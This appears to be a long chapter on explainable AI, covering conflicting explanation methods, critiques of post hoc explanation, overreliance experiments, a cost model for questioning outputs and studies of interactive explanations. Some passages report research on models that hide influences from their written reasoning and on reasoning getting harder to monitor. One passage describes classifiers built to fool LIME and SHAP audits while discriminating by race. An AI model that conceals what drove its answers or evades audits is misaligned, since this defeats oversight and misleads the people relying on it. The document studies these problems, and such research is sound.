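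### When explanations conflict or conceal

Two sound explanation methods can disagree about the same output. Suppose a model gives a risk of 30% to anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 100, and 5% to everyone else. For a patient with a reading of 80, a method that compares him with a typical patient at 125 will attribute 25 percentage points of his risk to blood pressure. A method that tries readings slightly above and below 80 will give blood pressure a weight of zero, because the risk stays at 30%. The first method explains why this patient's risk differs from a typical patient's, while the second measures the effect of a small change. A doctor who sees only "importance: 0" on the screen can't tell which method produced it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists inconsistency between methods, instability and limited fidelity to the model among the reasons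 that explanations do not restore confidence in a doubtful system.

When explanation methods disagree, an organisation can also choose which explanation to give. A lender that has to justify a refusal could run several methods and send the applicant an explanation that doesn't mention her postcode.

A dishonest developer can also build a model that produces misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both probe a model with altered cases, many of which look nothing like real people. The developer can add a filter that detects these cases and sends them to a harmless model, while real applicants go to one that discriminates. The explanation method then mostly probes the harmless model and reports harmless factors. Three of TalkToModel's four creators, Slack, Singh and Lakkaraju, had demonstrated this trick in 2020 with two colleagues. They built classifiers that decided by race alone, but the explanations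 often pointed to irrelevant features.

A user who can ask her own questions has some protection. If she changes only the race in a real applicant's record, the altered case still looks real, so the filter will probably send it to the discriminating model and the output will change. She would need permission to edit that field, and race would have to be an explicit input. A model that infers race from names or postcodes would be harder to catch.

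### The case against post hoc explanation

Babic and Cohen object to post hoc explanations even when nobody is trying to deceive. They argue that methods such as LIME give reasons that are not unique, are not the actual grounds for the decision and are produced only after it. The readable model that imitates the original must disagree with it in some cases, because if the two always matched, they would be the same model and nobody would need the opaque one.

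In the law school example, a straight line approximates the network's curved boundary well for average applicants, who have a test score of about 165 and a grade average of about 3.6, but poorly at the extremes. For an applicant with a score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 would be enough, but the network requires about 3.4. If she spent a year raising her average to 3.2 because of this explanation, the school would reject her again.

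Defenders of LIME can reply that the software would fit a new line for each applicant, close to her own position. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse. They compare it to the case of a man who hears that his date would happily see him again if he were over six feet tall, and who later learns that she is dating someone who is 5 feet 8 inches. If each applicant receives a different rule, they argue, none of those rules was the school's.

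This objection proves less than Babic and Cohen suggest. A curved boundary has different slopes in different places, so two applicants can receive different explanations that are both accurate about small changes to their own applications. The objection is stronger against how people use these explanations. An applicant who plans a large improvement will move outside the range where her explanation is accurate, and the explanation doesn't show where that range ends. Babic and Cohen also say they have no objection in principle to letting people run a model on their own inputs, though they think the benefits are limited. Their case is therefore against imitations of the model, and it mostly doesn't apply to what-if queries.

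Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health, and two colleagues made a related argument in 2021. They called explainable AI a false hope for decisions about individual patients, because current methods were unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that supporters expected. A doctor with one heat map cannot tell whether an odd highlight is a fault in the model, a fault in the explanation or a real sign of disease. Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. An auditor can compare thousands of heat maps and notice that the highlights repeatedly fall on the label that one hospital prints on its films.

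Medicine adds a further risk, because doctors are trained to think in terms of causes. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes. If "low cholesterol" appears among the reasons for a high risk of death, a doctor might try to raise the patient's cholesterol, even though a serious illness had lowered it.

### Language models that leave out their reasons

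Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can serve as a drill-down explanation, since the user can read every step and ask about any of them, but only if the written steps actually produce the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for this. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, include everything in the question that affected the answer, and be necessary, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

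Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint favouring one option, such as a remark that the user prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and detail were no sign of faithfulness.

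*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which cites those figures, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, 35.5%, and hints about what the user believed had the second lowest, 53.9%. Users often give this second kind of hint without meaning to, as when a doctor types "I think this is viral" before asking for a diagnosis.

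These percentages depend partly on the grading method. In earlier work, Young scored the same 10,276 responses with three methods, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also use artificial hints, which may not resemble the influences on a model in ordinary use. Even so, a user who relied on the best of the 12 models would miss about one planted influence in ten.

Most users see less than the researchers did, because many products show the final answer and hide or condense the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the difference between the two. A keyword count in the same research project found words acknowledging the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword counts are crude, because a text can contain such a word without stating that the hint affected the answer, but a gap of 59 points is too large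 to dismiss for that reason. The reasoning text is worth having for anyone who must act on the answer, even if it is incomplete.

Lyu and colleagues got round this problem for some tasks by having a language model translate a question into a computer program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of the final calculation because it performs it. But it cannot show why the model wrote that program rather than another, and many questions, such as whether an applicant seems motivated, cannot be turned into code. The doctor who mentioned a virus can do a simpler test by starting a new conversation without that remark and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

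### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. He also notes OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives researchers more reason to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a word.

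*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate those numbers into English. The method trains two language models together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. A closer match means the description must have carried more information. The systems score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match.

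The researchers also tested whether changing a description could change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activation suggested that it would end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then converted the edited description back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model's activation. After that, the model produced the new ending about half the time. Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. They repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer.

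Training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the numbers, whether or not it is true, and some descriptions contain falsehoods. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

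Lindsey reported that, by December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Complete explanation had proved difficult. Translation into text was proving easier, and the company's monitors for its live systems had begun to rely on such tools, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

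Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons in large language models represent one main concept each and that researchers can now understand them. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the reactions in *I Can See Everything* and judged the work important, but not a sign that the whole problem would soon be solved. Either way, these are tools for specialists. A nurse who received a translated activation would be reading another model's output, with false details she could not spot.

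### Reading too much into a correct explanation

An accurate explanation can still leave its reader with a false belief. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning. They showed each person three explanations of a model's score for one applicant seeking a higher credit-card limit: a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. Participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked something that an explanation could not answer, participants rarely said so and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions.

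Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest successful change had mattered most to the original score. Those features might only have been the ones that most easily moved the score past the threshold. All nine assumed that the feature with the steepest ICE curve was the most important. But an ICE curve shows what the score would be at other values of the feature. A man whose payment record is exactly average may have a Shapley value of zero for it, however steep his curve.

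Giving people more explanations didn't reliably help. When one dashboard showed all three explanations, participants tended to pick a favourite. They treated the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree with it and ignored them when they didn't. A chatbot answered each question with the right kind of explanation, but participants kept many of their earlier beliefs because it never told them they had misread the first explanation.

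Xuan and colleagues designed a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that checks each question against a list of what the explanation on screen can and cannot establish. If the question and explanation don't match, the chatbot tells the user why and then presents an explanation that can answer the question. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either a feature attribution or an ICE curve. One group had the explanation and a short note about it. Another also had a chatbot that pointed out mismatches but offered no alternative, and a third had the full Navigator. People in both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then took a ten-question test about new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people chose it.

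| Support before the test | Feature attribution | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out mismatches | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Scores also rose on the four questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature attribution. They would have fallen if people had just learned to pick "cannot tell" more often after hearing several times that an explanation could not answer their question. Extra practice may account for some of the gain, since the Navigator group took about 16 minutes over the study and the group without a chatbot took 10. The experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot that simply supplied the right explanation, so the evidence that supplying it is not enough comes from the nine interviews. Even with the full Navigator, people drew an unsupported conclusion, or at least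 failed to recognise the limit, on more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

People often seem to need such help. By an automated count, 77.5% of the questions they asked the two chatbots went beyond what the explanation in front of them could show.

### Why a fluent false answer can be worse than none

Suppose a nurse doubts 100 green ratings over several months, and 10 of them are wrong (the numbers are invented). If she can get no explanation, she asks a doctor to look at all 100 patients, and the doctor catches the 10 errors. Now suppose the hospital adds a chatbot, and in 90 of the 100 cases its explanation is that the rating already allows for the patient's medication. The chatbot has no access to that information and gives this explanation equally often for right and wrong ratings. The nurse believes it and sends only the other 10 patients to the doctor.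 On average, 9 of the 10 errors now get through, the same as if she had picked 90 patients at random for the doctor to skip.

The chatbot caused harm because she treated its sentence as evidence and dropped a well-founded doubt. If it had answered "I don't know", she would have kept that doubt. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that people think they understand the system better when they don't. *To explain or not to explain?* also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

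A fluent but misleading answer does more damage than a poorly written or obviously irrelevant one, which would prompt the user to look elsewhere. Asking the chatbot to elaborate may only produce more text of the same kind. The most useful reply here would have been "medication is not an input to this model", with a link to the list of inputs so the nurse could check it.

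## When questioning an output is worth the user's time

A faithful, readable explanation may still not be worth opening. The triage nurse had a specific reason to doubt one green tile, but she may see dozens of tiles in a shift. Most of them are probably right, and questioning a rating takes time she could spend with patients.

### The checking condition

Suppose the nurse can either accept an output or question it first. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, given everything she can see, and L the loss if a wrong output goes uncorrected. If she accepts the output without questioning it, her expected loss is p·L.

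If she questions it, she spends time c. Her questions lead her to correct a wrong output with probability d, so the errors she misses still cost p·(1 − d)·L on average. They may also lead her to overturn a right output. If that happens with probability f and costs M, it adds (1 − p)·f·M. Her expected loss is now:

c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M

Questioning is worthwhile when this is less than p·L. Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides gives the checking condition:

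p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid, and the right side is the time she spends plus the harm she can expect to do by overturning correct outputs. Both sides need the same unit, and minutes of staff time are convenient. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that questioning a wrong output leads to its correction | 0.5 |
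| L | Loss avoided by correcting a wrong output | 600 minutes |
| f | Chance that questioning a right output leads the user to overturn it | 0.02 |
| M | Loss from overturning a right output | 100 minutes |
| c | Time spent questioning | 5 minutes |

An L of 600 means the hospital would give up ten hours of staff time to prevent one such error. If the nurse is doubtful and p is 8%, the expected gain from asking is 0.08 × 0.5 × 600 = 24 minutes and the expected loss is 5 + 0.92 × 0.02 × 100, or about 6.8 minutes, so she should ask. If nothing about the patient seems odd and p is 1%, the gain is 3 minutes and the loss about 7, so she should accept the tile.

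The break-even value of p is (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M), which is 7 ÷ 302, or 2.3%. It would fall to 1% if a faster interface cut c to one minute, and rise to 11% if a less informative one cut d to 0.1. If d is zero, as with the chatbot that gave the same assurance about right and wrong ratings, questioning is never worthwhile.

Because p depends on what the user knows, questioning is more valuable when users can target the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 4 of 100 ratings are wrong. Questioning all 100 saves a net 508 minutes. If the nurse knows enough to pick out 20 ratings that include three of the four errors, questioning only those 20 saves a net 766 minutes. Also questioning the other 80 would lose 258 minutes, even though one of them is wrong.

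The person who spends time checking an output often doesn't bear the loss if it is wrong. If the nurse felt only a tenth of L and M, her gain at p = 8% would be 2.4 minutes, less than the 5.2 minutes she would spend, and she would skip a check that the hospital would want her to make. L can also be much larger than the harm to one patient. For example, a doctor who discovered and reported the asthma error in the pneumonia model would protect later patients too.

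### Five experiments with mazes

When deciding whether to open an explanation, people may roughly weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though few calculate it explicitly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is a strategic choice of this kind, whereas earlier researchers had tended to attribute it to mental shortcuts or misplaced trust.

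Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

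The first study varied task difficulty by giving its 340 participants small, medium or large mazes, with grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. People who saw only the suggestion overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. In large mazes, it reduced overreliance, and people chose the right exit more often. Tracing a highlighted path is much quicker than searching for the exit in a large maze, but it saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve from scratch.

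In the second study, the researchers made the explanation harder to use. They gave 170 new participants the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and compared them with the 170 people from the first study who had seen it highlighted. People overrelied more with the list than with the highlights in both medium and large mazes, and did no better with the list than with no explanation. Both formats described the same path, so the difference probably came from the effort of matching the words to the maze.

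The third study instead made mistakes in the large mazes easier to spot. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall. For another 15, the rest of the path turned blue. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion, but with so few people, this is weak evidence that overreliance can be eliminated. We also can't infer much about ordinary explanations from this result, because the software has to detect that the AI has broken a rule before it can turn the path blue, and software that can do that could reject the suggestion itself.

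In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The highlights again reduced overreliance.

The fifth study measured how much 76 people valued explanations. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation too. The lower offer started at 50 credits, and the software adjusted it after each of five choices to find the amount that made the two options equally attractive. Someone who settled at 70 credits was giving up 30 for the explanation. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

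The results fit the checking condition well. A larger bonus raises L, and a clearer path lowers c. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanation. A path through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, so d is close to 1 for anyone who looks. Feature attribution offers no such proof. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as well as the low stakes and the perfect explanations. Participants also couldn't ask questions, so the studies are better evidence for making explanations easy to check than for making them interactive.

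### When people can skip the explanation

Most people using everyday software seem content without explanations. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied widely used systems that adapt to their users and whose mistakes have minor consequences. The 21 people they interviewed tended to expect that viewing an explanation wouldn't be worth the effort, and some found the systems understandable without one. In a two-week diary study that followed, 14 people wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

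This is what the checking condition predicts when L is small. If 10% of suggestions are poor, each poor one wastes five minutes, and an explanation would prevent that loss half the time, reading it would save an average of 15 seconds per suggestion. Few explanations can be read that quickly. The diary result is therefore weak evidence about triage or bail, where an error can do far more harm.

A more recent experiment gave people decisions that at least resembled consequential ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw the suggestion alone or with the important features shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

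The researchers expected people to read the explanations. To catch unserious participants, they hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that case missed it. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. Yet they were not just clicking through, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% on first choices to 72.3% on final ones, and people who made their final choice in under two seconds did at least as well as those who took longer.

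The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is partly reasonable, because agreement lowers p. The AI was right about 73% of the time. If its errors were independent of the participants', it would be wrong in 16% of the cases where the two agreed and 41% of those where they disagreed. But 16% is still far above the break-even point in the triage example, and when the user and the AI make the same mistake, nothing prompts the user to question the output or look again.

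Closer reading might not have helped much. Participants who had no experience of AI and saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text was persuasive, but it barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

An explanation can also take attention away from better evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) fitted eye-tracking glasses to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom managed or helped manage wards. Each person reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan with explanations a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

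With explanations, people spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the advice panel, up from 18.8%, and 63.5% on the shift plan, down from 71.2%. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed. Many participants praised the explanations, though three had not noticed them.

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking and mainly reassured users. That is plausible, since a manager would notice from the plan that a suggestion leaves a shift short of experienced staff. However, the researchers did not measure whether people accepted the right suggestions, so some of the time spent on the plan may have been unnecessary. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate change in acceptance. If the researchers are right, users lose any better check that an explanation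 displaces, as well as the seconds they spend reading it.

### Making people think first

Designers can try to stop people from accepting outputs too easily by using cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick decisions and make the user think. For example, an interface can require users to give their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose.

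In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

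When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the same wrong ingredient to remove as the AI 64% of the time, compared with 48% with forcing. Forcing raised the rate of choosing the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI chose it 49% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Forcing did not improve performance across all cases combined. People found the best replacement for the right ingredient 33% of the time with forcing and 35% without it, a difference well within chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that forcing also made people rely less on correct suggestions. In terms of the checking condition, it raised f as well as d. Forcing also makes the user incur c for every output, however unlikely an error is. In the example with 100 ratings, a nurse required to question them all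 would lose a third of the time she could save by choosing well which ones to question.

Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to handle the AI's errors better with designs they liked and trusted less. On the full task, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking to overcome the AI's errors. Both they and other people improved at the simpler step of picking the ingredient to remove.

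Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested several aids with people choosing meals for diabetes. They found no significant gain in accuracy from AI-generated questions that prompted reflection, or from asking people to enter their own confidence, and they suspect the added effort interfered. With only 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

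The kind of thinking a design requires may matter more than the amount. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews, however, people found the what-if exercise more helpful.

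That result doesn't count against the nurse's what-if box, because participants had to work out the effects of a change themselves, while the nurse reruns the model to see them. The result does suggest that users' preferences are a poor guide to which questions will help them.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that users don't always want to find errors, although the checking condition assumes they do. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their decisions could determine who received real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers low risk and the other high risk. Participants could look at its prediction, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation.

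Some participants received a fixed bonus. Others had a bonus that depended on whether the borrower repaid, which gave them a reason to follow the AI. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, lists the bonuses as 50 cents and $1. Chan's preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), planned for 2,500 people in this part of the research.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on whether borrowers repaid were keener to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation. When the instructions drew attention to checking for unfairness, this group skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people on a fixed bonus. The gap almost disappeared when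 the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details.

These participants had reason to expect that an explanation would change what they did. When one showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, people were more likely to override its recommendation. Someone who doesn't read the explanation can follow the recommendation, keep the chance of a bonus and avoid knowing that the decision was discriminatory. That person has a reason to avoid the explanation even if it is quick to read, and might welcome a shorter or clearer one even less. The borrower who would benefit from it has no say in whether the loan officer opens it.

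Chan also found a more innocent reason why people neglect explanations. In a second experiment, participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

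That fact should have made the explanation more valuable, but the amount they would pay for it fell by 25.6%. If the gap was behind the label, they now had good grounds to discount the label, and if it wasn't, the label still deserved some weight. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through the reasoning. The triage nurse is in the same position, since her knowledge of the beta-blocker is most useful once she learns how much the pulse affected the rating. People in her position may think knowing the extra fact is enough.

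### Unwanted, or only too costly?

People who think simple displays are sufficient can cite the low rates at which users open explanations as evidence that few want more. The inference is reasonable for everyday tools, where a typical error is less trouble than reading about it. It is much weaker elsewhere, because click logs don't show why a user skipped an explanation. The output may be unlikely to be wrong, the explanation may be slow or uninformative, or the user may underestimate its value or prefer not to know what it contains.

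Surveys probably overstate users' demand for explanations, while usage figures can understate it. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) warns that people tend to accept a particular explanation when offered one, because they see no downside. Open questions avoid this problem but require people to imagine what they might have wanted.

The maze studies used a better method: they changed the effort required and measured whether behaviour changed. People who saw the path as a line on the maze caught more errors than those who got it as a list of directions. In a separate study, people gave up more pay for the line than for the list. The list therefore seems to have taken too much effort to use. A hospital could run a similar test by putting the answer to a common question one click away instead of five. If use stayed low, the number of clicks would be a less likely reason.

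The hospital would still need to know whether nurses were right to accept the ratings they didn't question. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely assess each output on its merits and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. A nurse who has seen hundreds of correct ratings may assume the average 1% chance of error for a patient whose rating has an 8% chance of being wrong. To check, the hospital could have a doctor independently reassess a random sample of the unquestioned ratings. If 10 of 1,000 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, below the 2.3% break-even point in the example, and questioning those ratings indiscriminately would have wasted time. If 50 were wrong, the nurses would be accepting too many ratings, whatever they said about wanting explanations.

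## Experiments comparing interactive explanation with simpler displays

In the maze experiments, people could look at an explanation but not ask questions. Other researchers have compared interactive tools with simpler displays, usually with online participants who judged loan applicants, students or defendants from a short list of facts. Interactive tools have helped people learn how a model works and made its help seem more useful. But they have seldom led to better decisions, and in some experiments people became more willing to accept wrong answers.

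### Understanding a model without deciding better

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured how well 199 people understood an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. In each version, some participants also saw a bar chart of how the applicant's weighted attributes added up to the decision.

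People who could change the details did better on a quiz about the algorithm and felt they understood it better. The bar chart improved quiz results but not people's sense of understanding. The interactive versions took longer to use, and the choice of interface didn't affect how much people trusted the algorithm. Nobody had to decide whom to admit, so the experiment doesn't show whether better understanding would have helped anyone overrule a bad decision.

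Two years later, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested decisions directly in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Crowdworkers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. One group had no AI help. In the static version, people saw the AI's prediction with the important features highlighted. In the interactive version, they could also change the defendant's details, or delete words from the biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Some groups had this help only while they practised.

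Liu and colleagues found that interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than static ones in any of the three tasks, and did not reduce overreliance. People in the interactive groups also spent longer on the study, about 12 minutes compared with about 7 for the others, though the others included the group without AI. Participants still rated the AI's help as more useful when it was interactive, at least in the two tasks about defendants. Liu and colleagues chose the sample size to detect small effects, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit by chance.

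They also tested the interactive tools in a situation where questioning might have been especially valuable. They trained the models for the two defendant tasks only on people aged at least 25 or 26, then included younger defendants in the test. The models were about 10 percentage points less accurate for the younger defendants. Interactive explanations gave people no advantage over static ones here either.

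The controls may have drawn attention to the wrong features. In the reoffending task, people who had used the controls were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their own decisions. In the pretrial task, they were less likely to name previous convictions, one of the three most predictive features. This could be partly because a what-if screen makes every feature equally easy to change, whether or not it matters much. Some people also had no plan for using the controls. In a pilot with 15 participants, one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

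### Chat assistants, dashboards and written guidance

A chat assistant could help users question a result by suggesting what to ask. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested several such assistants with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they made a first choice alone, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and then made a final choice.

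One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, a counterfactual and a what-if tool. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first chat offered a menu of questions, the second also steered people towards the features behind their first choice, and the third used GPT-4 to answer typed questions.

| Display | Final accuracy | Kept a right first choice when the AI was wrong | Corrected a wrong first choice when the AI was right | Average time for the study |
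|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chat | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 minutes |
| Steered chat | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between groups, and a person who accepted all the advice would have been more accurate than any group's average. Explanations made people more likely to change their minds, whether or not they should have. The GPT-4 chat group stood out because people who were right at first almost always switched when the advice was wrong. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which features mattered most to the model. Each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, so the figures for individuals are rough, but the difference from the advice-only group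 is much too large to be due to chance.

He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who receive an explanation of a system overestimate how well they understand it. In their data, people who felt they understood the system better also tended to overrely on it more, which fits this account but doesn't prove that one caused the other.

The GPT-4 group spent 40 minutes longer on the study than the advice-only group, or four minutes per application. Some of the extra time went on instructions and waiting for the chat, which called the language model an average of 13 times per application. A faster system would save time, but the more serious problem is that asking questions didn't help people recognise wrong advice.

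Unlike the triage nurse, participants had to view at least two explanations in each chat, whether or not they doubted the advice. In terms of the checking condition, c applied every time, and participants had little chance to save their questions for cases with a high p. More than three quarters had no background in machine learning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against making everyone question every output than against letting an experienced user follow up a particular doubt.

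*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary study that compared a language-model assistant with fixed written guidance. The researchers asked 42 people with relevant work experience to predict hourly bike rentals with help from a readable model of the same kind as the newer pneumonia model. They had deliberately trained the bike-rental model on too little data, and it made some implausible predictions, such as more rentals in high winds.

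All participants saw the model's predictions and its curves. During 16 practice cases, they learned the true number of rentals after each guess. One group could ask the assistant questions, and the other could open written answers to common questions. Participants then predicted new cases without either kind of help or any feedback.

Participants' predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. The average error was 101 in the chat group and 98 in the written-guidance group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also scored similarly on questions about how the model worked (50% and 47%) and where its errors were largest (34% and 31%, when guessing would score 17%). Neither group used the help much.

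Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this result, which seems too confident. From their figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 rentals in favour of the chat to about 15 in favour of the written guidance, and the improvement over the model was only about 21 rentals. The study also had no group without help, so it can't show that either kind of help was useful. Participants may have learned about the model's faults from the feedback, especially since the researchers chose half of the practice cases because the model did badly on them.

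### Fluent text without a conversation

People may rely more on AI advice simply because it comes with well-written reasons, even if they can't ask about them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Each group saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time, either alone or with neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

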